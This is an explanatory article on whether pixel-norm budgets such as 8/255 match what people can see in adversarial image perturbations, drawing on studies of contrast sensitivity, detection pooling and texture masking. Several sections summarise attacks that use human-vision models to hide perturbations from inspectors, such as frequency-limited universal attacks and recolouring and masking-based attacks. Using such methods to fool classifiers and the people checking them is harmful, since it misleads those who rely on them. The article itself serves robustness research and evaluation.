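A budget of 8/255 also excludes some changes that people do not notice. People did not notice the 8×12 rectangle on the cat until it reached 35 code values, more than four times that budget, but Inception V3 started to label the cat a lynx at 20. Between 20 and 35, the rectangle fools the classifier without the typical participant noticing, and testing a defence only at 8/255 does not cover such changes. Lowering the budget to 4/255 to exclude the visible attack on the panda would leave out even more of them. Raising it enough to include them would allow many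 more visible changes.

Four code values is not a general threshold for adversarial noise. Each key press replaced the picture in place, so any change could appear as a brief flicker, which is easier to spot than a difference between two separate pictures. Participants also knew that the picture would change and could return to the original at any time. Someone inspecting a single image has neither advantage. But participants had to remember the original unless they went back to it, and gradual changes can be hard to notice, so the method could also have raised some thresholds.

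The measurement for the attack on the panda is also rather coarse. Each key press added about a quarter of a code value to every entry, but the software rounded the result to whole code values. So the picture changed on only about one press in four, by one code value across the image.

The study was also limited by its use of three photographs and uncontrolled screens, and by letting each person decide what counted as noticeable. These problems affect the exact thresholds more than the comparisons between them, because the same people judged all ten perturbations with the same method. A defender of the Lp hypothesis would have to explain why the method itself made scattered red dots so much harder to notice than red dots around a cat's eyes.

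A smaller experiment found a milder disagreement between people and norms. For *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, 20 students and researchers looked at ten source images, each with up to 20 altered versions, and picked the five versions closest to the source. On average, an individual's picks differed from the group's by 0.73 choices, while the five closest versions by L1 norm differed from the group's by 1.18. L1 therefore matched most of the group's picks, though less closely than individuals did. The search that produced the altered versions already used human choices to favour similar images, which may have removed the cases where L1 would do worst. Participants ranked similarity rather than saying whether they could see a change.

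### Equal L2 norms in the laboratory

Sen and colleagues chose perturbations that they expected people to see differently. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) instead used a model of human vision to search for the most and least visible perturbations of a given L2 norm, then measured how well people detected them.

Suppose a model turns an image x into a list of responses f(x). For a small perturbation δ, the responses change by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at that image. The squared size of the change is

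‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

Among all perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, the one that changes the model's linearized response most is an eigenvector of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of that response. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If the model is right, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue should be the most noticeable perturbation and the one with the smallest should be the least noticeable. Berardino and colleagues call these two patterns eigen-distortions. If human thresholds follow the model, the ratio of the threshold for the least noticeable pattern to that for the most noticeable should be the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

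If L2 were the right measure of visibility, all patterns with the same norm would be equally noticeable, and the ratio of thresholds would always be 1. *Hierarchically Normalized Models of Visual Distortion Sensitivity* (Berardino, 2018) makes the same point about mean squared error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of entries. If mean squared error were the right measure, visibility would depend only on the strength of the distortion.

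To measure the thresholds, the team showed observers a photograph 18 degrees across on a calibrated screen. The original and the distorted version each appeared for one second, in random order, with a blank screen for half a second between them. Observers had to say which looked more distorted. They did this 120 times for each distortion, at different strengths, and the threshold was the L2 norm at which they were right 75% of the time. Unlike in the experiment with arrow keys, observers could not rely on a flicker or choose their own standard for noticing, and the researchers controlled the screen.

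A conference abstract gives the clearest numbers, although they come from a single observer and six photographs. In it, Berardino, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models*, report the difference between the two thresholds on a base-2 logarithmic scale:

| Model used to find the distortions | Log difference | Ratio of L2 norms at threshold |
|---|---|---|
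| Model of early human vision | 8.57 | About 380 |
| First neural network | 3.68 | About 13 |
| Second neural network | 2.19 | About 4.6 |

With the model of early vision, the least noticeable pattern needed about 380 times the L2 norm of the most noticeable one before the observer could detect it equally well. An L2 budget that kept the most noticeable pattern below threshold would therefore limit the least noticeable one to less than 0.3% of its own threshold. Because the model only approximates human vision, the thresholds for the observer's own most and least visible patterns could differ by an even larger factor.

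The full study used 10 observers for one set of models and 19 for another, with the same number of photographs. The model of early vision again produced a much larger ratio than the neural networks. It imitates cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex, and scales its responses according to local brightness and contrast. The model did worse as the researchers removed these steps, which suggests that the steps matter for visibility.

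Norms predict visibility much better for random noise. According to the abstract, two random patterns with the same L2 norm should have about the same visibility threshold. But an attacker chooses a pattern for its effect on a classifier, and there is no reason to expect that pattern to be as visible as random noise of the same norm. Someone who tested L2 only with random noise might well conclude that it works without having tested it on the patterns attackers use.

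A better measure is also hard to find. Berardino and colleagues trained their models to predict human ratings of distorted photographs. On ratings not used in training, a neural network reached a correlation of 0.86 and the full model of early vision reached 0.82. But the network was far worse than the early vision model at finding the patterns that people see most and least easily. A measure can therefore match human ratings of ordinary distortions and still fail on distortions that someone has deliberately searched for, as an attacker does.

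Later work has found similar failures. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, searched for pairs of distortions on which four models of early vision disagree most. They scaled each pair so that one of the models was equally sensitive to both distortions. For two of the models, the researchers found one distortion in the pair obvious and the other invisible, though they judged this by eye and did not measure thresholds. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) compared image quality measures with human thresholds for changes such as shifts and rotations, and found that none of the leading measures matched human behavior.

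### Large changes that look natural

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes two attacks that make large changes to a photograph without making it look fake. The first changes colours using a neural network that colours greyscale photographs, adjusting the colour hints given to that network until a classifier makes the desired mistake. To keep the result believable, it tries to preserve colours that are easy to predict, such as the grey of a road, and mostly changes things that could be many colours, such as an umbrella. The second adds texture from a photograph of the wrong class, chosen to be as similar as possible to the original.

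The researchers tested these images on 598 Mechanical Turk workers. Each trial showed an altered and an unaltered photograph for three seconds, and the worker picked the more realistic one. Workers who could not tell which was altered would pick the altered one 50% of the time. For comparison, the study also tested two ordinary pixel attacks, including stronger versions of one that were meant to match the size of the new attacks.

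| Attack | L-infinity, in code values | L2, as reported | Altered image picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 14 | 0.026 | 50.6% |
| Many-step pixel attack | 13 | 0.030 | 49.7% |
| Same attack, stronger | 54 | 0.118 | 35.5% |
| Same attack, strongest | 88 | 0.119 | 33.2% |
| Recolouring, most cautious | 108 | 0.059 | 47.6% |
| Recolouring, least cautious | 125 | 0.098 | 43.7% |
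| Texture, weakest | 50 | 0.041 | 43.3% |
| Texture, strongest | 80 | 0.080 | 40.6% |

(The L2 values are so small that they are probably averages per entry.)

The L-infinity norm poorly predicts which images workers picked here. The recolouring attacks have larger L-infinity norms than the strongest pixel attack, but workers picked the recoloured images much more often. L2 explains only part of the difference. The strong pixel attacks have the largest L2 norms in the table, but the mildest recolouring also has a larger L2 norm than the weakest texture attack, and workers still picked the recoloured images more often, though only by about 4 percentage points.

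Bhattad and colleagues go too far in calling their changes "imperceptible for humans" on the basis of scores close to 50%. The scores varied a great deal with what the photograph showed. For the ordinary many-step attack, workers picked the altered image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser (a duck) and 27% of the time when it showed a photocopier. This difference would be strange if both pictures in a trial were versions of the same photograph. More likely, workers compared an altered photograph of one thing with an unaltered photograph of another, and some chose the picture whose subject they preferred.

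In that case, the experiment measured whether the altered images look natural, and workers could not have noticed that an umbrella had changed colour. Someone with the original beside them might see the difference at once, but an inspector without it would have little reason to suspect a believable umbrella, even if some of its entries had changed by more than ten times the 8/255 budget.

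## Contrast sensitivity and the summing of small changes

Perturbations with equal pixel norms can look very different, partly because people see some scales of pattern much better than others, and a norm on code values doesn't account for spatial scale. Vision scientists have measured these differences in sensitivity for decades. Their standard model of detection also adds up small changes with a kind of norm, but it first converts the change to contrast and weights each spatial frequency by how well people can see it.

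### Measuring contrast sensitivity

To measure a contrast sensitivity function, an experimenter shows an observer a grating, a pattern of soft-edged light and dark stripes, on a plain grey background and finds the threshold, which is the lowest contrast at which the observer can reliably detect the stripes. The experimenter then repeats this for finer and coarser stripes. Sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, so a person who needs a contrast of 0.5% has a sensitivity of 1/0.005, or 200. Many laboratories use Gabor patches, which are gratings that fade out smoothly towards the edge, because an observer might detect a sharp outer edge instead of the stripes.

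For stationary grey patterns, the contrast sensitivity curve is an upside-down U. IPL-UV's *CSFs of the Standard Spatial Observer* puts the peak for adults at about 2 to 4 cycles per degree. According to *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), sensitivity falls for fine stripes because the eye's optics blur them. This blur can account for the whole loss when people look straight at patches with a fixed number of stripes. The paper attributes the loss for coarse stripes to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells in the visual system suppress each other's responses.

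This second loss shrinks when a pattern flickers, so the flicker in Sen and colleagues' experiment may have made broad, smooth changes easier to notice than in a still image.

ModelFest provides thresholds for a wider range of patterns. Its data file holds four thresholds from each of 16 observers for each of 43 patterns. HDR-VDP's *ModelFest* lists the patterns, which include Gabor patches, blurred spots, an edge, a line, a checkerboard, noise and one natural scene. The observers saw them on a grey background of 30 candelas per square metre. ModelFest specified images about 2 degrees across that faded in and out within half a second. Even under these controlled conditions, thresholds varied between observers with a standard deviation of 3.7 decibels, a factor of about 1.5 in contrast, according to Ashraf and colleagues.

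Watson and Ahumada (2005), in *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*, fitted a range of simple models to these thresholds. A later formula from Ahumada and Watson, in *A spatial standard observer based on contrast energy*, gives the shape of the sensitivity curve, where f is the spatial frequency in cycles per degree:

S(f) ∝ e^(−f/7.4) − 0.85·e^(−(f/1.9)²)

The first term makes sensitivity fall as stripes get finer. The second lowers it for coarse stripes and has almost no effect above about 5 cycles per degree. The formula peaks at about 3.2 cycles per degree. For patches of the same size, it predicts the following thresholds:

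| Cycles per degree | Contrast needed, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 1.05 times |
| 8 | 1.8 times |
| 16 | 5.2 times |
| 20 | 8.9 times |
| 30 | 35 times |

For fine patterns, sensitivity halves with roughly every 5 extra cycles per degree, so its logarithm falls in a straight line as frequency rises. In *The Field of View, the Field of Resolution*, Watson fitted a simplified model, the pyramid of visibility, to published measurements. The model relies on this same relationship, which Ashraf and colleagues find holds only above about 10 cycles per degree for stationary patterns.

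### Light, size and colour

The contrast sensitivity function changes with the viewing conditions. Ashraf and colleagues combined measurements from 18 studies into one model, castleCSF, that covers several of these conditions.

In dim light, sensitivity grows with the square root of the light reaching the retina, so with a quarter of the light, a person needs about twice the contrast to see a pattern. In brighter light, sensitivity levels off, and for stationary grey patterns it starts to drop above about 1,000 candelas per square metre. Dimming a screen reduces sensitivity to fine patterns more than to coarse ones, which moves the peak of the sensitivity curve towards coarser stripes.

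Enlarging a patch of stripes makes it easier to see, but only up to a critical area, which is smaller for finer stripes. Sensitivity also falls with distance from the point where a person is looking, and it falls faster for fine patterns. A faint, fine perturbation in the corner of a photograph may be visible only to someone who looks directly at that corner.

Contrast sensitivity follows a different curve for colour patterns. If an attacker raises the red values and lowers the green ones in one stripe, then does the reverse in the next, the stripes differ mostly in colour. If the attacker raises both in one stripe and lowers both in the next by the same amounts, the stripes differ mostly in brightness. The two perturbations have the same pixel norms, but as the stripes get finer, people lose sight of the colour ones sooner. Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate of about 12 cycles per degree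 for the finest red-green pattern that people can see by colour alone, whereas the ModelFest observers detected grey stripes at 30. Coarse colour stripes don't become harder to see in the way coarse grey ones do, because lateral inhibition is much weaker for colour.

It is harder to say whether people are more sensitive to colour or to brightness overall. In the units Ashraf and colleagues use, red-green sensitivity looks higher than grey sensitivity, but they point out that the scale for each colour direction is arbitrary. Some of their colour patterns probably contained small differences in brightness, which observers could have used to detect the patterns.

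The model's typical error across all 18 studies is 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5, which is similar to the difference between one observer and another. This error is calculated after adjusting the overall level of sensitivity separately for each study, since laboratories differ in their methods and equipment. The University of Cambridge's *CSF models as functions of spatial and temporal frequency* lists an adjustment of 1.02 for ModelFest and 1.66 for an older study. The shape of the curve is therefore better known than its exact height, so predicted ratios between patterns' thresholds are more reliable than the predicted threshold for any one pattern.

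### The standard detection model

Most perturbations are not gratings, so researchers need a way to get from a sensitivity curve to a prediction for an arbitrary pattern. One widely used answer is the Spatial Standard Observer, which grew out of the ModelFest work. Information Display's *The Spatial Standard Observer* describes how it compares two images:

1. Subtract one image from the other. The images must be in units of contrast, so the code values need converting first, which depends on the screen.
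2. Filter the difference by the contrast sensitivity function. This strengthens the frequencies that people see well and weakens the rest. It also slightly weakens diagonal patterns, which are harder to see than horizontal or vertical ones.
3. Multiply the result by an aperture, which gives less weight to places further from the point where the viewer is looking.
4. Combine the remaining local responses r₁, r₂, … into a single number.

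The last step uses Minkowski pooling:

D = (|r₁|^β + |r₂|^β + … + |rₙ|^β)^(1/β)

D can be scaled so that it equals 1 at the detection threshold. A perturbation with a D of 3 would then have to be reduced to a third of its strength to reach the threshold.

This is the same formula as the Lp norm, with β in place of p, but vision scientists apply it to filtered contrast. The filtering matters more than the exponent. For example, shuffling entries can turn broad stripes into fine noise without changing any Lp norm, but the filter in step 2 weights the two very differently. Even an exponent of 3, which came closest to matching human judgements in Sen and colleagues' experiment, can't make up for leaving out the filter.

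Published values of β vary. Information Display (2007) gives about 2.4. Ramirez and Watson, in *A Standard Observer for Spatial Vision*, found that about 2.9 fit the average ModelFest thresholds well. They got a slightly better fit by splitting the image into separate channels for different frequencies and orientations before pooling, but judged the simpler model the best compromise.

Castle CSF also uses pooling. To combine brightness with two kinds of colour difference, it multiplies each contrast by its sensitivity and takes the square root of the sum of squares, which is pooling with β = 2. For a plain disc on a plain background, it uses an exponent of about 3 and assumes that people detect the disc by its edge. Doubling the disc's width doubles the length of its edge, which raises predicted sensitivity by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The edge assumption fits Sen and colleagues'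 suggestion that the edges of their altered square made it easier to notice.

### Two gratings with equal norms

Suppose a plain grey image of 240×240 pixels appears at 120 pixels per degree of visual angle, the resolution used for ModelFest, so it is 2 degrees across. An attacker adds vertical stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly by up to 4 code values. In one version, each cycle is 30 pixels wide, which gives 4 cycles per degree (120/30). In the other, each cycle is 6 pixels wide, which gives 20 cycles per degree.

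Before rounding to whole code values, both perturbations have an L-infinity norm of 4/255. Both also have the same L2 norm, since a complete cycle of either grating has an average squared change of half the squared peak:

4/255 × √(240 × 240 × 3 / 2) ≈ 4.6

Their contrasts are equal too, at 4/128, or about 3%, if luminance is proportional to code value. The filter is the first step that treats them differently:

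S(4) / S(20) = 0.572 / 0.067 ≈ 8.5

Pooling does not change this ratio. Both gratings cover the same area and their local responses rise and fall in the same way, so the sum increases D by the same factor for both, whatever the value of β. The model therefore predicts that the coarser grating's strength, as a multiple of its detection threshold, is about 8.5 times the finer one's. The two would be equally detectable if the finer grating's strength were raised to about 34 code values, or if the coarser one's were lowered to about half a code value, which an 8-bit image cannot store accurately.

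Even if either sensitivity were off by 50%, the two would still differ greatly. But the ratio applies only to detection. When two gratings are well above threshold, people tend to see their contrasts as much more similar than their thresholds suggest, so the coarser stripes would not necessarily look 8.5 times as strong.

### Why β lies between 2 and infinity

The exponent affects how much easier a pattern becomes to see as it covers more of the image. If n equally sensitive places each respond with strength r, then D is r·n^(1/β), and the threshold falls in proportion to n^(1/β). When a pattern covers 16 times the area, the prediction depends on β as follows:

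| β | Fall in threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 2 times |
| Infinity | None |

With an exponent of β = 2, the viewer would make full use of the extra area. *Discrete analysis of spatial-sensitivity models* (Nielsen and Wandell, 1988) discusses models of this kind, which treat early vision as one linear filter and then take the Euclidean length of its responses. With an infinite β, only the strongest response would count, and extra area would make no difference. Measurements usually fall in between, and many researchers use an exponent of 3 or 4.

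An L-infinity budget therefore allows the same strength however much of the image a pattern covers, although people can see large patterns at lower strengths. An L2 budget reduces the allowed strength too much as the area grows. When the area grows by a factor of 16, the strength must fall by a factor of 4, although a factor of 2 would keep the pattern at threshold if β is 4.

The traditional explanation for the in-between value is probability summation. Suppose that many separate detectors look at different parts of a pattern, that each has its own random noise, and that the viewer sees the pattern if at least one of them responds. A larger pattern gives the viewer more chances, much as buying more lottery tickets gives a better chance of winning something. If detector i misses its part with probability e^(−rᵢ^β), then the probability that they all miss is

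e^(−r₁^β) × e^(−r₂^β) × … × e^(−rₙ^β) = e^(−(r₁^β + r₂^β + … + rₙ^β))

The chance of detection then depends only on the sum inside the Minkowski formula. In this account, β describes how steeply each detector's success rate rises with contrast. Psychometric functions for faint patterns on plain backgrounds are quite steep, which researchers have used to justify a β of about 4.

When there is no pattern, r is 0 and the miss probability is 1, so the derivation assumes that the detectors never respond without a pattern. Signal detection theory instead assumes that noise produces some evidence on every trial. Probability summation may therefore give the right exponent from a false assumption about the detectors.

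Another explanation is that people do add up responses from the whole pattern, but that each place first squares its response and contributes some noise. If n places respond to a contrast c, the total signal is proportional to n·c². Independent noise grows only as √n, so the sensitivity index is

d′ ∝ n·c² / √n = √n·c²

To keep d′ constant as n grows, c must fall in proportion to n^(−1/4). Minkowski pooling with β = 4 predicts the same scaling, although no step in this calculation uses a fourth power.

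Baldwin and Meese support a model of this kind, which they call "noisy energy". They mapped how each participant's sensitivity varied across the visual field, then increased the contrast of their patterns wherever that person was less sensitive. After this correction, thresholds still followed the fourth-root rule, both at the centre of gaze and further out. With a single sensitivity setting, the model accounted for 56 thresholds in and near the centre. With one more setting, it accounted for all 84, including those in the periphery.

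In castleCSF, sensitivity to a small patch grows with the square root of its area, as with β = 2, and then levels off as the patch gets larger. At the critical area, between these two ranges, it grows with the fourth root. Larger patches extend into parts of the visual field where people are less sensitive, so without a correction like Baldwin and Meese's, summation could seem to stop at a smaller area than it does. The levelling-off in ordinary experiments may be partly due to this lower sensitivity rather than to a limit on how much area people can combine.

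The two accounts of the fourth-root rule give similar predictions for patterns on a plain background, so the dispute has little practical effect there. The psychometric function may be less steep on a textured photograph. If so, and if probability summation is the right explanation, β would be lower, and values measured on plain grey would not apply to photographs.

### From thresholds to limits in code values

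An attacker can use the same measurements to hide a perturbation. In *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) replace the usual single limit on every entry of the perturbation with 64 limits, one for each of a set of standard patterns. Their perturbations are universal, meaning that one fixed perturbation has to fool a classifier on many images, so they can't adapt it to hide in the details of a particular photograph.

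The 64 patterns come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The method divides each colour channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. The patterns range from a uniform block to one that alternates rapidly in both directions. The screen and viewing distance determine each pattern's spatial frequency, from which a model of contrast sensitivity can estimate its threshold.

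Deng and Karam assume a viewer 60 centimetres from a screen with a maximum luminance of 175 candelas per square metre and about 33 pixels per degree. They also treat luminance as proportional to code value. With their constants, the threshold for a horizontal or vertical pattern, as the largest change to any pixel, is approximately

0.68 × 10^(2.87 × (log₁₀(f / 5.4))²) code values

The detection threshold is lowest at 5.4 cycles per degree, a slightly finer scale than the peak of the ModelFest formula. The method divides the threshold by 0.7 for patterns at 45 degrees, since people see them less well.

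The limits in the attack need not equal these thresholds. Deng and Karam multiply each one by a factor that rises smoothly from a low-frequency setting to a high-frequency setting, with the midpoint at 4 cycles per degree. For MINC, a dataset of photographs of materials, the settings were 0 and 3. This gives the following values for some of the 64 patterns:

| Pattern in each 8×8 block | Cycles per degree | Threshold, in code values | Limit for MINC, in code values |
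|---|---|---|---|
| Half a cycle across | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 cycles across | 6.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 3.5 cycles across | 14.4 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 3.5 cycles across and down | 20.4 | 8.6 | 26 |

The thresholds vary by a factor of more than 12. A change of 8 code values is nearly 12 times the threshold for the second pattern but slightly below the threshold for the last, so no single limit on pixel changes could suit both.

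By the same formula, the thresholds for the two gratings in the worked example are about 0.8 and 5.6 code values, on a screen with pixels small enough to show them. Their ratio is 7.4, fairly close to the 8.5 from the ModelFest formula. At RobustBench's L-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, the coarser grating would be about five times its threshold and the finer one would be below its threshold.

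Deng and Karam's limits for MINC let fine patterns exceed the threshold, which they found made the attack more effective without making the change much more obvious. Even limits set exactly at threshold would not guarantee that the combined perturbation was below it, because an attack can use all 64 patterns at once. If all 64 were at threshold and reinforced each other at the corner of a block, that pixel would change by about 50 code values. Minkowski pooling of the 64 responses with β = 4 would give a D of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. The perturbation also repeats these patterns across hundreds of blocks, which would make it even easier to see.

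Deng and Karam compared their method with a similar universal attack that had an L-infinity limit of 10. On average, their method fooled four classifiers slightly more often on four of six texture datasets and slightly less often on the other two. On MINC, for example, the rates were 94.0% and 94.4%. They judged their perturbations to be much less visible, based on printed examples and a computed index of texture similarity, but did not test this with human observers. In one comparison, the index favoured a rival method whose colour distortions they considered plainly visible.

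*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method and suggests that it can remain effective because classifiers can be very sensitive to patterns that people see relatively poorly. On ImageNet, with limits at twice the threshold, perturbations made only of middle-frequency patterns fooled a classifier far more often than those made only of low or high frequencies, and slightly more often than an ordinary universal attack with an L-infinity limit of 10. Adding high frequencies to the middle ones raised the success rate to 91.7%.

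The method takes little account of colour vision. It applies thresholds for brightness patterns separately to the red, green and blue channels, although equal changes to the three channels affect brightness by very different amounts. In the earlier paper, perturbations made only of low frequencies mostly produced visible patches of colour.

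## Masking by brightness and texture

Contrast sensitivity functions describe how well people see patterns on plain grey. A photograph has patterns of its own, which can hide a change, such as fine grain, that would be obvious in a clear sky. Vision scientists call this masking. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) includes several forms of masking in a list of ten basic properties of human vision.

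### Weber's law

The brightness of the background matters even when it has no texture. Weber's law holds that the smallest detectable change in luminance, ΔL, is a constant fraction of the background luminance L:

ΔL / L = constant

In bright conditions, people need about the same contrast at every light level. In dim light they need more, as the previous section explained. If a dim background's luminance falls to a quarter, the smallest visible luminance difference, ΔL, falls only to a half. Near total darkness, ΔL hardly falls at all, because people need some minimum amount of light to see anything.

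Blackwell's measurements from 1946 consist of over 400,000 observations of small discs against backgrounds ranging from 0.00001 to about 3,000 candelas per square metre. These figures come from *Metric fitting results*, part of the documentation for HDR-VDP, a program that predicts visible differences between images.

### Thresholds on natural backgrounds

In *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes* (2017), Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler studied masking in realistic scenes by dividing 1,204 greyscale photographs into millions of patches, each 0.8 degrees wide. They sorted the patches by mean luminance, RMS contrast and similarity to the target observers would look for. A similar patch has much the same spatial frequencies and orientations as the target, wherever its light and dark bars fall.

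Three observers looked for a faint grating of 4 cycles per degree or a plaid pattern of the same frequency. Half the trials contained the target, and observers said in each trial whether it was there. They never saw the same background twice, so their task was much like inspecting an unfamiliar photograph without the original.

The threshold rose in a nearly straight line with each of the three properties. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, summarise the result as a product:

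threshold ∝ luminance × contrast × similarity

The formula that Sebastian and colleagues fitted subtracts small constants from two of the terms:

threshold ∝ L × (C − 0.015) × (S − 0.071)

For the grating, this predicts the following changes across the range of backgrounds they tested:

| Background property | Lowest | Highest | Rise in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance, as a share of the maximum | 0.09 | 0.50 | 5.6 times |
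| RMS contrast | 0.06 | 0.29 | 6.2 times |
| Similarity to the grating | 0.16 | 0.38 | 3.5 times |

Together, these effects multiply to change the threshold by a factor of about 120. Part of that variation comes from Weber's law, because the threshold here is measured as an amount of light. If it were measured as contrast, it would still vary by a factor of about 21. Sebastian and colleagues mostly varied one property at a time, but Zhang and colleagues report that later work confirmed that the effects multiply.

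The constants come from a simple model that scores how closely each patch matches a copy of the target. Scores vary between natural patches even when there is no target, and they vary more for patches that are bright, high in contrast or similar to the target. A target is detectable only if it raises the score by more than this variation. People's thresholds were about 2.8 times as high as the model's but followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.98.

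The formula does not work for a perfectly plain background, where it would give a negative threshold. Sebastian and colleagues point out that their model would make almost no errors there, whereas noise in the human visual system sets a lower limit on what people can detect.

In *Local masking in natural images*, Alam, Vilankar and colleagues (2014) built a database that shows how masking varies within a photograph. According to *Visual masking in natural scenes*, a fuller account of the work, they used 85×85-pixel patches, each about 1.9 degrees wide, from 30 natural images. For each patch, they measured the contrast at which people could detect vertically oriented noise of 3.7 cycles per degree, which gave a map of thresholds for each image. The thresholds varied with the patch's complexity, fineness of texture, sharpness and brightness.

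### Viewers look for the plainest spot

Random pixel noise resembles many adversarial perturbations more closely than a grating does. In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk added soft-edged patches of noise to greyscale photographs and asked 13 observers to choose the noisy version from a pair, while the original also stayed on the screen. Observers sat 50 centimetres away, at 30 pixels per degree, and had no time limit.

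The noise threshold was lowest on plain grey and higher on every photograph. Observers said that they concentrated on the spots where the noise was easiest to see. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of the plainest small square within the noisy area predicted thresholds well, while the contrast of the whole image was not a useful predictor. Squares of about 9×9 pixels, or 0.3 degrees, were large enough. The threshold rose with the 0.74th power of this standard deviation, so a background ten times as variable could hide about 5.5 times as much noise.

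A perturbation that covers the whole image is difficult to hide. Even if it is invisible across nine-tenths of a photograph, a viewer who checks the sky may still find it. Averaging masking over the whole picture would miss this.

### Divisive normalisation

The usual explanation for texture masking is divisive normalisation, in which the activity of similar cells reduces each cell's response. Leaving out an overall scaling constant, Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues (2026), in *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, write the response as

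R = D^(p+q) / (s^p + w₁D₁^p + w₂D₂^p + …)

D measures how strongly the image stimulates a channel, a group of cells tuned to a particular spatial frequency and orientation. D₁, D₂ and so on are the same measure for similar cells nearby, and the weights w determine how much each counts. The constant s matters mainly at low contrast. *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking* (Watson and Solomon, 1997) combined this kind of division with a contrast sensitivity function and a set of channels for different frequencies and orientations.

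A simple case shows why the threshold rises. Suppose the background and the target are the same pattern, and every D equals the total contrast c. If the weights add up to 1, then

R = c^(p+q) / (s^p + c^p)

When c is much larger than s, this is approximately c^q. A small increase Δc then changes the response by about q·c^(q−1)·Δc. If people notice the increase once the response has changed by a fixed amount, the threshold is

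Δc ∝ c^(1−q)

With q = 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in background contrast would raise the threshold fivefold.

Hassan and colleagues tested masking directly by having seven observers look for a small striped patch on top of a larger area of identical stripes. Raising the contrast of the larger area from 15% to 40% increased thresholds at the centre of gaze by a factor of 1.4. This corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.34, compared with 0.74 for noise on photographs and roughly 1 for gratings on natural backgrounds.

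The different tasks may explain some of this. Hassan and colleagues showed observers the same background with and without the target, and Winkler and Süsstrunk kept the original on the screen. But observers in the study by Sebastian and colleagues had to distinguish the target from the random structure of a background they had never seen. Texture may therefore hide a perturbation better from someone who can't compare the image with the original.

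How far the effect extends is also uncertain. Hassan and colleagues estimated that, away from the centre of gaze, the normalising area has a standard deviation of 0.65 degrees for stripes of 1 cycle per degree, and a quarter of that for stripes of 4 cycles per degree. At the centre of gaze, enlarging the background stripes made no difference, and they could not explain why.

### Maps of just-noticeable differences

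Engineers who compress images or add hidden watermarks often use a map of just-noticeable differences, which estimates how much each pixel can change before people notice. Chou and Li published a widely used version for greyscale images in 1995. For each pixel, it calculates one threshold from brightness and another from texture, then keeps the larger.

The luminance term depends on b, the average code value around the pixel:

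- If b is 127 or less: 17 × (1 − √(b/127)) + 3
- If b is above 127: 3 × (b − 127)/128 + 3

The texture term also depends on g, which measures how sharply code values change around the pixel in the direction of greatest change:

g × (0.0001b + 0.115) + 0.5 − 0.01b

On a plain background, the threshold is lowest at mid-grey, at 3 code values, and rises to 6 at white and 20 at black. The bright half fits Weber's law, under which the smallest visible change is a fixed percentage of the background light. On a screen whose luminance is a power of the code value, a fixed percentage change in light requires a fixed percentage change in code value, so the threshold should double from 127 to 255. The threshold in the map also rises steeply towards black, although under Weber's law it should fall to almost nothing there. This is probably because the law fails in dim light and because light from the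 room washes out the darkest parts of the screen.

Here is how a flat limit of 8 compares with the map in four places:

| Patch | b | g | Luminance term | Texture term | Threshold | Limit of 8, relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sky | 127 | 0 | 3 | −0.8 | 3 | 2.7 times |
| Moderate texture | 127 | 40 | 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.8 times |
| Strong texture | 127 | 100 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 0.7 times |
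| Plain shadow | 32 | 0 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 0.7 times |

A change of 8 should be visible in the sky but not in the strong texture, although it has the same L-infinity norm in both. At mid-grey, the map's threshold reaches 8 only when g is about 69, so only quite strong texture would hide the change. Later maps often add the two terms and subtract part of the overlap, which raises the threshold where both are large.

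Chou and Li set their constants for a viewing distance of six times the image height, which gives about 54 pixels per degree for an image 512 pixels high. The figure of 3 code values therefore applies to their viewing conditions, and the threshold might be different for someone sitting closer or using another screen.

The threshold also depends on the pattern of the change. In the previous section, Deng and Karam's formula gave a threshold of 0.7 code values for a smooth pattern of about 6 cycles per degree on their assumed screen. A perturbation with this pattern could stay under 3 code values at every pixel and still be several times above the threshold. A map that sets a separate limit for each pixel does not account for how the changes combine into a pattern.

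### Moving changes into complex regions

Some researchers have used masking to make adversarial perturbations less visible. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) compares changes to a cluttered desk with changes to a plain black bag on the floor, and recommends perturbing areas like the desk because people are less sensitive to changes there.

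Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, apply the idea to sparse perturbations, which change only a small share of the pixels. They compare three altered versions of the same photograph:

| Limit on each changed pixel | Pixels changed | Their description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | Clearly visible |
| The same limit everywhere | 2.7% | Clearly visible |
| A limit that depends on local variation | 2.7% | Imperceptible |

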